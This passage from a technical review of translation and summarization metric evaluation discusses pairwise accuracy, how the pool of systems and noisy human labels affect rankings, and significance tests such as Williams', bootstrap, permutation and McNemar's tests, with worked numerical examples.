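Finding more statistically significant differences between evaluators does not prove that a ranking is more valid. An alphabetical ranking would be perfectly stable and would separate every pair, but it would be useless. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true ranking to compare with. The close match between SPA and PA is somewhat reassuring because it shows that SPA did not gain its stability by measuring something unrelated to human preferences, but it cannot show which measure is right about the few evaluators they rank differently.

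### Metrics that are not averages

The permutation test assumes that a system's score is the average of its segment scores, which is not true for BLEU and chrF. BLEU adds up its counts of matching word sequences over the whole test set before dividing, so long segments count for more than short ones.

In a simplified version that counts only single words, averaging segment scores can rank two systems in the opposite order from pooling their counts. Suppose a test set has two segments, and both systems produce 2 words for the first and 20 for the second. System A matches the reference on 1 of 2 words and 18 of 20, and system B on 2 of 2 and 12 of 20. The average share of matched words per segment is 0.70 for A and 0.80 for B. Adding up the counts first gives 19 of 22 (0.86) for A and 14 of 22 (0.64) for B.

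Lavie and colleagues acknowledge this objection, calling averaging "technically incorrect" for BLEU, chrF and several other entries, but they keep it because it makes the calculation faster. Thompson and colleagues list averaging as a limitation and point out that one could recompute such metrics for every permutation.

The effect on the 2025 averages was probably small, because BLEU scored 0.767 under PA, which does not require segment averages, and 0.770 under SPA. The error could be larger for a single language pair with few segments of very different lengths.

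### How the pool of systems tilts the ranking

SPA and PA both depend on which translation systems are compared. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) studied this dependence in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* by splitting MQM scores into adequacy and fluency. Adequacy errors change the meaning of the source, for example by omitting something, and fluency errors make the translation ungrammatical or unnatural. In the five WMT23 and WMT24 data sets they examined, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency in 26% to 33% of the system pairs. An evaluator's ranking of such a pair can match the adequacy ranking or the fluency ranking, but not both.

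The total human score mostly reflected adequacy. A ranking by adequacy errors alone had an average PA of 0.96 and an SPA of 0.94 with the full MQM ranking, compared with 0.76 on both measures for fluency errors alone. This is because raters deduct more points for errors of meaning and because the systems in the pool differed more in adequacy than in fluency. If all the systems are equally fluent, measuring fluency does little to help an evaluator rank them.

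To reduce the second effect, Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems from the existing translations. For each segment, they ranked the translations by adequacy and gave the best one to the first artificial system, the second best to the next, and so on. They did the same for fluency and combined the two sets into a balanced pool. The table shows four of the 13 evaluators they tested, with ranks in brackets. AdequacyX and FluencyX are versions of MetricX that they trained only on adequacy errors and only on fluency errors, respectively.

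| Evaluator | PA, WMT pool | SPA, WMT pool | PA, balanced pool | SPA, balanced pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 XXL | 0.889 (1) | 0.862 (5) | 0.805 (7) | 0.815 (7) |
| MetricX, retrained | 0.862 (7) | 0.845 (8) | 0.833 (3) | 0.829 (3) |
| AdequacyX | 0.881 (4) | 0.866 (4) | 0.847 (1) | 0.833 (1) |
| FluencyX | 0.697 (13) | 0.720 (12) | 0.676 (12) | 0.675 (13) |

CometKiwi fell behind the retrained MetricX under both measures. Shayegh and colleagues attribute this to CometKiwi's stronger leaning towards adequacy, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with AdequacyX rising to first place in the balanced pool. The reversal shows that the pool can affect which evaluator ranks higher, but not that the balance between adequacy and fluency is the reason.

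PA and SPA can also differ on whether an evaluator is closer to adequacy or to fluency. Suppose the p-values for a pair are 0.01 by adequacy, 0.60 by fluency and 0.35 by the evaluator. Under PA, the evaluator agrees with adequacy, because both prefer the first system. Under SPA, it is closer to fluency, because 0.35 is nearer to 0.60 than to 0.01. In practice, Shayegh and colleagues found that the two measures generally led to the same conclusions.

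Shayegh and Kazemi criticise the artificial systems as unrealistic. Sorting translations by quality widens the gaps between the systems' averages and makes each system's scores unusually uniform, which distorts the p-values that SPA relies on. They instead keep the real systems and weight them unequally. In their version of SPA, a pair's weight is proportional to the product of its two systems' weights.

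Shayegh and Kazemi measure the balance of a pool by adequacy's share of the combined variance of the systems' adequacy and fluency scores. For English–German, this share was 23% in WMT21, 93% in WMT22 and 78% in WMT24. WMT's pools therefore do not always favour adequacy, and a change in an evaluator's rank between years may partly reflect a different mix of systems. Nobody knows the right mix, so they let the researcher choose the balance. When they varied it, the order of several MetricX and xCOMET variants changed repeatedly on the WMT23 Chinese–English data but stayed largely the same on the WMT24 English–German data.

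Shayegh and Kazemi removed one system at a time from each of 11 data sets and compared the resulting rankings of evaluators. The average Kendall's tau between two such rankings ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 across the data sets. At 0.67, about one pair of evaluators in six changes order, although each pool contains only one system that the other lacks. Holding the balance between adequacy and fluency constant did not remove this variation, and its main cause is still unknown.

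## Close pairs and noisy human labels

The choice of systems also determines how many comparisons are easy. When one system is much better than another, almost any evaluator orders the pair correctly, and the human order is almost certainly right too. Close pairs are harder for both evaluators and people, so low agreement on them can mean that the evaluator judged badly, that the human labels are wrong, or both.

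### Outlier systems

In WMT's 2019 results, most metrics correlated strongly with human scores across all systems. In seven of 18 language pairs, however, the correlation fell as the organisers narrowed the comparison to the best systems. It approached zero or turned negative when only four were left, so metrics seemed unable to judge good systems.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, used the same data to test this. They sorted the systems by human score and calculated Pearson's correlation over a moving window of four or eight neighbours, from the worst systems to the best. Small groups of similar systems gave unstable correlations at every level of quality. For German–English, with a window of four, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation on the top four was −1, although the two groups share three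 systems. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to show whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve.

An outlier, a system far better or worse than the rest, can make a useless metric look good. To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues measured each system's distance from the median human score and divided it by 1.483 times the median of those distances. They removed systems with a result above 2.5. Suppose seven systems score 50, 70, 72, 73, 74, 75 and 76. The median score is 73 and the median distance is 2, so the worst system's result is 23/2.97, or about 7.7, and it is removed. A cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations from the mean would not remove it. Its low score inflates the standard deviation, which leaves it only 2.2 standard deviations from the mean.

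The table shows Pearson correlations before and after this step. ESIM is a trained neural metric, and YiSi-2 compares a translation with its source rather than a reference.

| Language pair | Systems | BLEU | ESIM | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 → 20 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 → 9 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 → 10 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.99 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

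In English–German, YiSi-2 gave the worst system a low score, but its scores for the other systems were unrelated to the human scores. In Gujarati–English, removing a poor system raised the correlations because the metrics had scored that system too high. Removing it hides a real failure, so researchers need to report the correlations with and without it.

Pairwise accuracy (PA) limits the influence of outliers. The 22 English–German systems form 231 pairs, of which 41 involve at least one of the two outliers. A metric that orders those 41 correctly and guesses on the rest has an expected PA of 59%, which looks much less impressive than a correlation of 0.92.

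### Clear and unclear human differences

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) introduced PA in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, using far more data than WMT had. They collected 3,344 system pairs that Microsoft had evaluated between 2018 and 2021. Both systems in a pair translated the same sentences, and bilingual raters scored about 500 sentences per system from 0 to 100. The researchers then grouped the pairs by the p-value of a significance test on the human scores.

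The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracies and pair counts. COMET-src and Prism-src are reference-free versions of the neural metrics COMET and Prism.

| Evaluator | All pairs (3,344) | p below 0.001 (1,176) | p from 0.001 to 0.05 (541) | p above 0.05 (1,627) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 99.2% | 90.6% | 70% |
| COMET-src | 83.2% | 98.1% | 89.1% | 70% |
| Prism | 80.6% | 98.3% | 86.3% | 66% |
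| chrF | 75.6% | 96.2% | 75.0% | 61% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 94.6% | 74.3% | 60% |
| Prism-src | 73.4% | 88.9% | 77.4% | 61% |

COMET's lead over BLEU is about 5 percentage points on the clearest pairs, 16 on the middle group and 9 on the closest pairs. Most metrics get the clearest pairs right, so no metric can lead by much there. On the closest pairs, the human order is often due to chance, which no evaluator can predict. The middle group separates the evaluators best, but it contains only a sixth of the pairs.

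Kocmi and colleagues report that the 12 metrics they tested stayed in the same order when they removed the closest pairs or kept only the middle group. Most did, but Prism-src rose from 11th place on all pairs to 7th in the middle group.

In 203 pairs, the raters significantly preferred one system and BLEU scored the other higher. The median BLEU difference in these pairs was 1.3 points, although researchers had commonly treated a lead of one or two points as reliable.

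An evaluator can also influence which pairs reach the raters. Microsoft used BLEU to decide which new versions of its systems to evaluate with human raters. Among 161 significantly different pairs of an older and a newer Microsoft system, BLEU was right on 99.4%, the highest of any metric. On 246 comparisons with other companies' systems, it was right on 90.7%, compared with 98.4% for COMET. Versions wrongly rejected because of their BLEU scores never appeared in the data, which may explain BLEU's high score on Microsoft's own systems. Kocmi and colleagues also suggest that pairs preselected by BLEU may be easier for all metrics.

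### Pairs with realistic score gaps

Developers usually compare a new system with one that is almost as good. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, tested evaluators on such comparisons. They surveyed recent summarization papers and found an average reported improvement of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human reference. They then calculated Kendall's $\tau_b$ only over system pairs whose evaluator scores were close.

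The human scores came from two data sets, SummEval with 16 systems and REALSumm with 25, each with 100 judged summaries per system. On pairs of systems at most 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart, ROUGE's tau was 0.08 in SummEval and 0.0 in REALSumm, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs. Without ties, a tau of 0.08 means ROUGE ordered 54% of the pairs correctly. BERTScore's tau in SummEval fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth of pairs.

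This selection differs from Microsoft's because it uses the difference in evaluator scores instead of the difference in human scores. Two systems with nearly equal ROUGE scores may differ clearly in quality, so part of the drop reflects real failures by ROUGE. Each evaluator is also tested on a different set of pairs, so when two evaluators are compared on their own closest pairs, the result depends on both their quality and the difficulty of those pairs.

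The human scores were also uncertain. When the researchers ranked the systems by human scores on two random samples of 100 documents, the two rankings had a tau of only about 0.8 to 0.85, so 8% to 10% of the system pairs changed order. Close pairs presumably changed most often. The closest fifth of SummEval's system pairs also contains only 24 pairs. Deutsch, Dror and Roth call their results the best available estimates and warn that there may be too few human judgments for a definite conclusion.

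### What a score gap means

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, estimated how likely people are to prefer a system that leads by a given BLEU margin, such as one point. They used 6,530 system pairs, an extension of Microsoft's earlier data. For each size of lead, they took the 300 pairs with the most similar leads and counted how often the human scores favoured the system with the higher BLEU score. They did the same for nine other metrics and fitted a smooth curve to each.

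WMT has also examined how large a lead in an evaluator's scores must be before the human difference is probably significant. It separately estimates when the difference in the evaluator's scores is significant, regardless of the human judgments. The table gives the lead needed for 80% agreement in the 2024 study and for 80% confidence in the WMT25 analysis by Lavie and colleagues. COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 are on a scale from 0 to 100.

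| Evaluator | Humans prefer the same system (2024) | Human difference is significant (2025) | Evaluator's own difference is significant (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 2.34 | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| chrF | 1.63 | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| COMET-22 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.53 | 4.8 | 0.46 |

A statistically significant lead in an evaluator's scores is therefore weak evidence of a difference that people would notice. A lead of 0.87 BLEU is usually significant when tested on BLEU scores, but human judgments are likely to differ significantly only when the lead is more than three times as large. Testing on more sentences makes the problem worse, because even a tiny lead then becomes significant.

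The 2024 thresholds are rough. BLEU's fitted curve reaches 80% agreement with human judgments at a difference of 2.34 points, but the unsmoothed data reached it at about 3.5, and BLEU never reached 90%. The type of comparison matters more. A lead of 2 BLEU points agreed with the human order in about 90% of cases when one system was an improved version of the other, but in about 55% when different teams had built them. Kocmi and colleagues advise against using BLEU and chrF to compare unrelated systems. Microsoft's use of BLEU to select versions may explain some of this difference, because the newer data set includes the older one.

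The thresholds also change with the test set. For the WMT24 data, 80% confidence in a significant human difference required a BLEU lead of 5.4 points in English–German, 11 in English–Spanish and 1.4 in Japanese–Chinese. The required COMET-22 lead was between 1.7 and 2.1 points in all three pairs. Metric accuracy can change too. The 2024 study found CometKiwi-22, which works without a reference, to be the most accurate metric and recommended it as the main metric for translation. In WMT25, its PA was 0.515, barely better than guessing. Removing systems tuned on metrics raised its soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) only from 0.526 to 0.551, so those systems explain little of the change. The harder texts and less common languages of 2025 are a more likely cause.

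### How label errors change an evaluator's accuracy

All these figures measure agreement with human labels, some of which are wrong. Suppose an evaluator orders a share $a$ of pairs correctly and the human labels are wrong on a share $e$. There are no ties. The evaluator agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the observed accuracy is:

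$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

With $e = 0.2$, a perfect evaluator scores 80%. An evaluator that is right on 90% of pairs scores 74%, and one that is right on 85% scores 71%, so a true gap of 5 points shrinks to 3. An evaluator that guesses scores 50%. Independent label errors therefore move scores towards 50%, which preserves the expected order of the evaluators but makes their differences harder to detect.

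The error rate is not the same for all pairs. Suppose two outputs differ in quality by $d$ points and the human score difference equals $d$ plus a random error that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The label is wrong when the random error is large enough to reverse the sign, which happens with probability

$$e = \Phi(-d/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $d$ is 0, there is no correct order and the label is a coin toss.

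Repeated ratings suggest a realistic value for $s$. In Zouhar and colleagues' contrastive ESA experiment, two raters of the same translation differed by 13 to 20 points on average. Normal errors with a standard deviation of 15 points per rating would produce an average difference of about 17 points, which is within this range. If different raters score the two outputs, $s$ is then $15\sqrt{2}$, about 21 points. The table applies the formula to a single rating of each output.

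| True difference | Label error rate | Score of a perfect evaluator | Observed gap when the true gap is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 41% | 59% | 0.9 points |
| 10 points | 32% | 68% | 1.8 points |
| 20 points | 17% | 83% | 3.3 points |
| 40 points | 3% | 97% | 4.7 points |

These figures are illustrative rather than measured. The noise is smaller when the same rater scores both outputs, because the rater's general strictness cancels out. The same formula applies to whole systems, but averaging over many segments makes $s$ much smaller.

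CometKiwi-22 agreed with Microsoft's raters on 84.3% of system pairs from 2019 to 2021 but on only 74.5% from 2022 and 2023. BLEU's agreement fell from 73.9% to 61.3%. One explanation from Kocmi and colleagues is that newer systems are closer in quality and harder for people to tell apart. Under the formula, an increase in independent label errors alone would have narrowed the gap between the two metrics, but the gap grew from 10.4 to 13.2 points, so such errors cannot be the whole explanation. Microsoft had also added new kinds of text and changed its rating method.

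### When evaluators and raters make the same mistakes

The formula fails if evaluators and raters tend to be wrong on the same pairs. Let $u$ be the evaluator's true error rate and $c$ the share of pairs on which both the evaluator and the label are wrong. The observed accuracy is then:

$$1 - u - e + 2c$$

Suppose $u$ and $e$ are both 20%. If the errors are independent, $c$ is 4% and the evaluator scores 68%. If the evaluator repeats half of the raters' mistakes, $c$ is 10% and it scores 80%, the same as a perfect evaluator. Label errors of this kind can change the ranking, because evaluators score higher when they copy the raters' biases.

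Evaluators trained on human scores are at particular risk of repeating raters' errors. If raters overlook mistranslations in fluent text, a metric trained on their scores may also fail to penalize them. More labels from the same kind of rater would not reveal the problem.

Errors can also overlap without a shared bias, because close pairs are hard for both the evaluator and the raters. Suppose that half of the pairs are easy, and the evaluator and the raters make no mistakes on them. On the other half, the evaluator and the labels are each wrong 40% of the time, independently. The evaluator then agrees with the labels on 100% of the easy half and 52% of the hard half, or 76% overall. Putting the average error rates into the first formula gives only 68%. Researchers should therefore apply the formula separately to each group of pairs with similar margins.

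Real evaluators make many of the same errors. Mathur and colleagues compared the decisions of BLEU, TER, chrF, YiSi-1 and ESIM with the human results on 1,362 system pairs. More than half of each metric's errors were common to all five. They attribute this to shared biases, but wrong human labels would produce the same pattern, because five metrics that correctly order a mislabelled pair all appear to be wrong. Only new human judgments of those pairs could distinguish the two explanations.

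### How well raters agree with each other

A second set of labels makes it possible to estimate the error rate. If two raters have the same error rate $e$ and make independent mistakes, they agree on a share $1 - 2e(1-e)$ of pairs. With $e = 0.2$, they agree on 68% of pairs, while a perfect evaluator agrees with each of them on 80%. An evaluator can therefore agree with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other. Under these assumptions, such an evaluator is more accurate than a single rater, but biases it shares with the rater could produce the same result.

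WMT25 collected two ESA ratings of each translation in 14 language pairs. The second set arrived too late for a full analysis, so the main ranking uses only the first, and each human score behind it in these language pairs comes from a single annotation. Lavie and colleagues list the results against the second set separately.

They also tested how well the second ratings identified catastrophic translations, which they define as those with a first rating below 10. The table gives F1 scores for some of the languages that the systems translated English into.

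| Target language | Second human rating | GPT-4.1 | Source-only sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 76% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 39% | 18% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% | 26% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% | 14% |
| Russian | 13% | 15% | 13% |

Raters agreed well in Arabic and Bhojpuri, where some systems had produced the wrong language or dialect. In Russian, the second rating predicted the first no better than a sentinel metric that does not use the translation. Raters may agree that a Russian translation is poor but disagree on whether it deserves 5 points or 25. The automatic evaluators also had an advantage because the organisers chose each one's threshold to maximise F1 on the same data.

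Tencent reports a smaller test in support of its own judge, TransRubric. Ten annotators with degrees or training in English scored three translations of each of 217 texts. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, according to *Hy-MT3*. On average, an annotator preferred the same translation as the gold standard in 54.7% of pairs, compared with 59.9% for TransRubric. Three annotators did better than TransRubric.

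The gold standard averaged the same ten annotators' scores after experts had revised them, which should have favoured the annotators. Their low agreement with it suggests that many pairs were close, though the treatment of ties could also have lowered it. Tencent also calls TransRubric more stable because its score varied by only 3.3 points between runs. But this compares one judge's repeated answers with the opinions of ten different people, and a judge can make the same mistake in every run.

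### Ways to deal with noisy close pairs

Dropping close pairs makes the remaining labels more reliable. In Microsoft's 2021 data, keeping only pairs whose human scores differed significantly removed 49% of the pairs and raised COMET's accuracy from 83.4% to 96.5%. The higher figure is weak evidence of how well COMET judges the small improvements that developers usually need to evaluate. It also depends on the annotation budget, because collecting more ratings makes more differences significant, which adds harder pairs to the test.

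With the noise assumed above, two equally good translations receive scores at least 25 points apart 24% of the time. A filter that keeps all pairs of single outputs with such a gap would therefore keep many pairs that have no correct order.

Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) keeps all the data by weighting pairs by their margin, but the margins are noisy too. Under the same assumptions, the human scores of two equally good translations would differ by 17 points on average. This noise lowers the PDP of every evaluator. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has one of 21, even an evaluator that reproduces the true differences exactly has an expected PDP of about 0.69. A low PDP may therefore be due to noisy labels as well as a poor evaluator.

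Averaging several raters reduces the noise. Four independent raters per output halve it, so a true difference of 5 points becomes as easy to label correctly as a difference of 10 points with a single rater. Each additional rater helps less. If each rater's noise has a standard deviation of 15.6 points, the label for a 5-point difference would still be wrong about 24% of the time with ten raters. Averaging also doesn't remove bias that the raters share, and it hides real disagreement. If half of the raters prefer a literal translation and half prefer a free one, the averages make the two translations look equally good, although no rater thinks they are.

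Changing how raters compare systems may help more than collecting more ratings of the same kind. In their summarization study, Deutsch and colleagues recommended that raters compare similar systems directly instead of scoring many systems of very different quality. WMT's contrastive form of ESA partly does this by showing raters three translations at once.

Keeping ties as a separate class avoids forcing an order onto pairs that have none. On a scale from 0 to 100, however, equally good outputs rarely get identical scores, so researchers have to choose a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie. A higher threshold keeps more random differences from being labeled as preferences, but it also turns more small, real differences into ties.

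Researchers can instead report results separately for easy and hard cases. Deutsch and colleagues recommend reporting correlations for several sizes of score gap alongside the overall figure. *Beyond correlation* (2024) groups items by how uncertain the human labels are when evaluating language-model judges, because a single overall correlation can hide important differences between human and machine labels. Grouping by human disagreement requires several ratings per item, and each group's result is less certain because the group contains fewer pairs than the full data set.

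## Testing whether one evaluator beats another

In WMT25's segment-level ranking, chrF came second with a score of 0.554 and BERTScore third with 0.553. The gap could reflect a real difference between the two evaluators, or only the particular texts and translation systems in the gold set. Significance tests help researchers judge which is more likely.

### Why the test must be paired

Suppose evaluators A and B judge the same 1,000 pairs of outputs, with no ties. A is right on 780 pairs and B on 750. The 95% confidence interval runs from 75.4% to 80.6% for A and from 72.3% to 77.7% for B. The intervals overlap, so A's lead looks as if it could be due to chance. But separate intervals ignore how the evaluators did on the same pairs:

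| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 720 | 60 |
| A wrong | 30 | 190 |

The evaluators had the same result on 910 pairs. Only the other 90 can show which one is better, and A was right on 60 of them. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points, which excludes zero. If A and B had reached the same accuracies on two separate sets of 1,000 pairs, the interval would run from −0.7 to 6.7 points.

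The paired interval is narrower because the variance of a difference between two estimates $a$ and $b$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

Evaluators tend to fail on the same hard or mislabeled pairs, so their errors usually have positive covariance. A paired test removes this shared variation from the comparison.

Two evaluators can differ significantly even if their confidence intervals overlap, and this would be true even with separate gold sets. If both estimates then have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the gap between the estimates reaches 3.9 standard errors, but a gap of 2.8 is already significant. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, found that the intervals of nearly all the summarization metrics they compared overlapped,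 but paired tests showed significant differences between some of them.

Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, also warn against the shortcut of testing separately whether each evaluator's correlation with the human scores is above zero. One evaluator can pass this test and another fail it even when their correlations do not differ significantly.

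### Williams' test for two correlations

Graham and Baldwin wrote at a time when papers on new translation metrics rarely tested whether an improvement over BLEU could be due to chance. They proposed a test that Evan Williams had published in 1959 for two correlations that share a variable, here the human scores $H$. It needs the number of systems $n$ and three Pearson correlations: $r_{AH}$ and $r_{BH}$ between each evaluator and the humans, and $r_{AB}$ between the evaluators. The test statistic is

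$$t = \frac{(r_{AH}-r_{BH})\sqrt{(n-1)(1+r_{AB})}}{\sqrt{2K\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\frac{(r_{AH}+r_{BH})^2}{4}(1-r_{AB})^3}}$$

with

$$K = 1 - r_{AB}^2 - r_{AH}^2 - r_{BH}^2 + 2\,r_{AB}\,r_{AH}\,r_{BH}$$

The p-value comes from Student's t distribution with $n-3$ degrees of freedom. The table shows the formula's results for a one-sided test with 14 systems and A leading by 0.05.

| $r_{AH}$ | $r_{BH}$ | $r_{AB}$ | $t$ | p-value |
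|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.68 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 3.06 | 0.005 |
| 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The same lead is far from significant when the evaluators correlate with each other at 0.80 and clearly significant when they correlate at 0.98. Graham and Baldwin therefore advise against ranking evaluators by how many rivals they significantly beat, because an evaluator that resembles many others would have more significant wins without being any better.

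When the test was applied to the metrics in WMT's 2012 competition, about 60% of the metric pairs in Spanish–English differed significantly. TerrorCat had the highest correlation there but was not significantly better than the next four metrics. In the six other language pairs, the share of significant differences ranged from 3% in Czech–English to 82% in English–French. No metric significantly beat BLEU in every language pair.

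Williams' test assumes that scores are normally distributed, which Deutsch and colleagues found to be generally false for summarization data. Its formula includes the number of systems but not the number of segments, so it treats every system's average score as exact. It also doesn't clearly apply to a by-item correlation, which is an average of many correlations. *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics* (Graham, Mathur and Baldwin, 2015) listed the lack of significance tests among the main obstacles to evaluating metrics at the segment level.

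The test also rarely detects differences between moderate correlations, as the last row of the table shows. In WMT's 2019 German–English data, where the metrics had an average correlation of about 0.9, Williams' test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics. When Deutsch and colleagues shifted the correlations to an average of 0.6, only 3 remained.

### Bootstrap intervals for new systems and new inputs

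Resampling methods don't require scores to be normally distributed. The bootstrap simulates collecting a new gold set by drawing entries from the existing one with replacement, so some entries appear several times and others not at all. The researcher recalculates the correlation on many of these samples and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Since the scores form a table of systems by inputs, the researcher can redraw the inputs, the systems or both. Deutsch and colleagues call these methods BOOT-INPUTS, BOOT-SYSTEMS and BOOT-BOTH. BOOT-INPUTS gives an interval for the same systems on new texts, while BOOT-SYSTEMS gives an interval for new systems on the same texts.

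To compare the methods, they randomly split the systems and inputs of three summarization data sets into halves. On one half, they calculated a confidence interval for the correlation between one metric, QAEval, and human judgments, then checked whether it contained the correlation on the other half. The table shows how often it did so over 1,000 splits at the system level. TAC'08 has 58 systems and 48 inputs. The Fisher transformation is a standard formula that assumes the scores are normally distributed.

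| Method | TAC'08 | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher transformation | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| BOOT-INPUTS | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| BOOT-SYSTEMS | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| BOOT-BOTH | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Deutsch and colleagues recommend BOOT-BOTH because its intervals came closest to containing the correlation on the other half of the data 95% of the time. This is stricter than the usual requirement that a 95% interval contain the true correlation 95% of the time, because the other half's correlation is itself an uncertain estimate. With normal errors and equal halves, a correct 95% interval would contain the other half's correlation only about 83% of the time. By that standard, BOOT-SYSTEMS does fairly well and BOOT-BOTH is sometimes too wide. BOOT-INPUTS is too narrow by either standard, so the choice of systems adds a lot of uncertainty that resampling inputs alone does not capture.

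The BOOT-BOTH intervals were wide. For ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences shared with a reference summary, the interval for the system-level Kendall correlation was 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC'08 and −0.09 to 0.84 on SummEval. Deutsch and colleagues calculate that ROUGE-2 could be ordering 9% to 54% of system pairs wrongly on SummEval.

### Permutation tests

A bootstrap can also test the difference between two evaluators if both are recalculated on the same samples. Deutsch and colleagues prefer a permutation test like the one in soft pairwise accuracy, except that it swaps the scores of two evaluators instead of two translation systems. Their recommended version, PERM-BOTH, works as follows:

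1. Standardise each evaluator's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.
2. Calculate A's lead, which is its correlation with the human scores minus B's.
3. For each output, toss a coin to decide whether to swap A's score with B's.
4. Calculate the lead again from the two mixed tables of scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the lead is greater than the original one.

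Standardising matters because evaluators use different scales. If A scores from 0 to 100 and B from 0 to 1, a mixed table could contain 80 for a poor translation and 0.9 for a good one. Their order would then depend only on which evaluator produced each score. Standardising does not change either evaluator's own correlation with the human judgments.

PERM-INPUTS tosses one coin per input and swaps all the scores for that input together. PERM-SYSTEMS does the same for each system.

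Measuring a test's power requires two evaluators, one known to be better than the other. Deutsch and colleagues created such a pair from ROUGE-1 by giving one copy only a random share of each summary's words. They counted how often each test detected the full version's advantage in 1,000 trials on SummEval. PERM-BOTH had the highest power regardless of the share of words. BOOT-BOTH had less power, and almost none at the system level. Williams' test almost never found a difference.

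The experiment does not show how often PERM-BOTH reports a difference between equally good evaluators, because the two versions always differed. A test can gain power by underestimating uncertainty, and the algorithm gives some reason to worry that PERM-BOTH does this. Suppose the humans give three systems average scores of 1, 2 and 3 over a million inputs. Evaluator A gives the same averages, and B gives 1, 3 and 2. Their correlations with the humans are 1 and 0.5, so A leads by 0.5.

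With one coin flip per output, each system's mixed average falls almost exactly halfway between A's and B's. Both mixed tables have averages of about 1, 2.5 and 2.5, so the lead is always close to zero and the p-value is practically 0. PERM-SYSTEMS has only eight possible combinations of swaps, and two of them give a lead of at least 0.5, so its p-value is 0.25, which is more sensible for a difference that depends on the order of two systems.

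Deutsch and colleagues expect conclusions from PERM-BOTH to hold for new systems as well as new inputs. The example casts doubt on this at the system level, because enough inputs can make almost any lead significant, no matter how few systems there are.

On the summarization data, few metrics consistently beat the others under PERM-BOTH. At the system level, BERTScore and QAEval, which Deutsch and Roth helped develop, stood out on TAC'08 and SummEval, but the test found no significant difference between the two. At the level of single summaries, BERTScore significantly beat all other metrics. No other metric consistently beat every version of ROUGE. The results on REALSumm were less clear, possibly because its creators chose summaries by their metric scores, while SummEval's creators chose them at random.

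### McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap for accuracies

When every result is simply right or wrong, researchers can use McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It considers only the pairs on which exactly one evaluator is right. If the evaluators are equally good, each is equally likely to be the right one, so the count follows the same distribution as coin tosses. For the 60 and 30 pairs in the earlier example, the two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least that uneven in 90 tosses:

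$$p = 2\sum_{k=60}^{90}\binom{90}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{90} \approx 0.002$$

A paired bootstrap draws 1,000 pairs with replacement, keeping both evaluators' results for each pair together, and recalculates the difference in accuracy. The table compares the earlier example with one in which the evaluators have the same accuracies but make their mistakes independently.

| | Overlapping mistakes | Independent mistakes |
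|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 585 |
| Only A right | 60 | 195 |
| Only B right | 30 | 165 |
| Both wrong | 190 | 55 |
| McNemar's test, two-sided p-value | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| Bootstrap samples in which A does not lead | 0.1% | 6% |

A is right on 78% of pairs and B on 75% in both columns, so readers cannot tell from the accuracies alone whether A's lead is significant. A benchmark also has to include the result for each item.

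Deutsch and colleagues describe a permutation test that compares two question-answering models by swapping their answers to randomly chosen questions. Swapping makes no difference where both models are right or both are wrong, so, as in McNemar's test, only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result.

McNemar's test assumes independent pairs, which is reasonable for a benchmark with one pair per prompt but not for WMT's data. When a segment has 14 translations, each appears in 13 pairs, so one unusual translation can affect many results. As an extreme example, suppose each input supplies ten pairs that always have the same result. If A alone is right on six inputs and B alone on three, the correct p-value is 0.51. Counting the pairs separately gives 60 against 30 and a p-value of 0.002. A bootstrap avoids this error if it resamples whole inputs, with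 all their pairs, rather than single pairs.

### How WMT25 assigned ranks

WMT25 used PERM-BOTH with 1,000 resamples and a significance threshold of 0.05. To save time, Lavie and colleagues ran the resamples in blocks of 100 and recalculated the p-value after each block from all resamples so far. They stopped early if the p-value was below 0.02 or above 0.50.

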